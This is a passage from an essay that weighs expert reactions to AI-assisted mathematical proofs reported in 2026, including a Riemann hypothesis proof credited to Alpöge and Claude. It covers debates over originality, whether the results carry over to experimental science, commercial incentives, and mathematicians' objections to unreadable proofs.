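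The mathematical results have refuted part of this argument. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and most computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Models found that both were false. A system that only repeated the consensus would have tried to prove them and failed. But people had already asked both questions, so the results do less to refute Wolf's more important claim, that models don't come up with the questions. One of his examples was the idea of using CRISPR to edit genes, and Claude's discovery of the ART repeats falls well short of that.

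Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who sells subscriptions to a newsletter critical of the AI industry, responded to the Riemann proof two days after Alpöge released it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls it "truly, genuinely amazing". He maintains that:

- Claude could not have done it alone, because Alpöge shaped the work throughout;
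- the result doesn't mean that AGI has arrived;
- as far as he has heard, the proof has introduced no new techniques or concepts;
- it relied on Lean and on Mathlib, whose two million lines took people years to write and have no equivalent in medicine or business.

His first claim is reasonable for this proof but not for the year as a whole. OpenAI's staff seem to have supplied little of the mathematics in the Navier–Stokes proof and none of the central idea in the unit distance proof. His claim about techniques was premature, since Alpöge had described at least one unfamiliar idea and almost nobody had studied the code. Marcus also says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have.

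Marcus also made a bet that will be easier to score. In December 2024, he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI systems would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus staked $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000. One task is to translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The autumn's formalizations come close, although nobody has tested a system on a random sample of papers. Another is to make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement, and nothing reported so far in the experimental sciences qualifies.

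When asked in March 2025 why AI had made no discoveries of its own, Yann LeCun said that it eventually would, but that language models in their current form would not. His prediction about language models was wrong if a mathematical proof counts as a discovery. His broader claim, that a system trained mostly on text won't reach human-level intelligence, sets a higher standard and remains open. He has since founded a company that develops world models, the alternative he recommends.

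François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test how well systems handle unfamiliar problems, revised his view earlier. He had argued that language models mainly retrieve and recombine memorized patterns. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the puzzles in December 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough and accepted that it could adapt to new tasks, but said it wasn't AGI. He proposed instead that AGI will have arrived when nobody can design tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Chollet also has a stake in this, because he co-founded a startup that pursues another approach.

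### Does the ability carry over to experimental science?

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, calls the Riemann proof the greatest intellectual feat in history and argues that raw intelligence therefore can't be what holds models back in other fields. He thinks they lack only specialist knowledge, context and other practical requirements. In the same Hindustan Times report, he predicts that models will soon automate all of AI research and greatly speed up biology. Meta sells its own models, so it has an obvious reason to promote this view.

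His argument assumes that intellectual difficulty lies on a single scale, with mathematics at the top. That makes it hard to explain why the agents in the shadow evaluation were excellent at engineering but poor at judging evidence. They ran on older models, though, so the next generation might do better. The Leiden Declaration had warned in June against treating success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the declaration also claims developers have a strong commercial incentive to exaggerate.

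Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, draws a narrower conclusion than Wang. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Like Marcus, he thinks AI's progress depends on whether its results can be verified, but the two disagree about how many real-world problems allow that.

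The evidence supports a position between theirs. Lean isn't essential to discovery, because OpenAI's model found the unit distance proof without it. When Wei announced the Olympiad result in 2025, he stressed that the model had gone beyond tasks with simple, automatic checks. Laboratory tests can also verify results, as they do for protein binders, though much more slowly and less conclusively.

Recent claims in physics provide little evidence either way. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a proposed way to define the Standard Model on a lattice, along with November's approach to quantum gravity. Both are theoretical proposals, so they don't show that models can learn from experiments.

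### Must a new idea be a new theory?

Some disputes about originality would continue even if everyone agreed on what the models had done. Mathematicians distinguish problem-solving, which answers questions others have posed, from theory-building, which creates concepts that change the questions. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI, expects that within a few years people won't be able to compete with AI at problem-solving. Peter Woit replied in *Requiem for a Field?* that he had never cared for that kind of mathematics and hadn't yet seen AI do anything new that mattered to him, a view compatible with Tsimerman's prediction.

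The unit distance proof contains a new idea if a new connection between known areas counts as one, as in Tao's remark from March. No result from 2026 clearly contains a new theory, though the Riemann proof may prove to once people understand it. Requiring a new theory would also exclude most human research, so it is a poor test of a model.

The objection that models haven't produced another theory of relativity is stronger against some of the developers' larger promises than against Altman's. Amodei's compressed century of biology might well require new theories, and Wolf had that forecast in mind when he asked for an Einstein. Altman promised only "novel insights", not a theory on the scale of relativity.

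### Is a proof nobody understands a contribution?

Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng doesn't consider the proof mathematics. In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, an achievement in helicopter technology that has nothing to do with mountaineering.

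Brian Conrey, a specialist in the hypothesis, called the proof the biggest thing ever to happen in mathematics and doubted that any human was about to find it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. After consulting Amodei, Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, and acknowledged that people might view the timing cynically. The timing is a good reason to be wary of the company's publicity, but Conrey has no such connection to the company that would explain his enthusiasm.

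Cheng's comparison leaves out what people can do with a theorem once they know it is true. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis held. The guarantee is now unconditional, and nobody needs to understand Alpöge's code to use it. Many other theorems also assume the hypothesis. But mathematicians were already nearly certain that it was true, so they wanted a proof mainly for what they could learn from it, and they have barely begun to learn from this one.

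The Association for Human Mathematics, which also objects to unreadable proofs, asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI two days after the company's October release. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the association said "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and rejected the claim that the release advanced mathematics. It called publishing more than 700 files at once a display of power rather than scholarship.

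The group then had 752 members and has since passed 1,000, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*. "Vegetarian" members refuse to work with AI companies or to write papers with chatbots, while "vegans" avoid AI in their research altogether. Some are worried about their jobs, so they too have a financial interest, though a much smaller one than the companies'. Sam Raskin of Yale, who chose the vegetarian pledge, says he keeps hearing of leading figures in mathematics who quietly take money from Anthropic or OpenAI. If he is right, readers can't always tell which experts are independent.

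The Clay Mathematics Institute must decide whether Alpöge can receive its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says that the rules date from before AI and that the institute hasn't decided.
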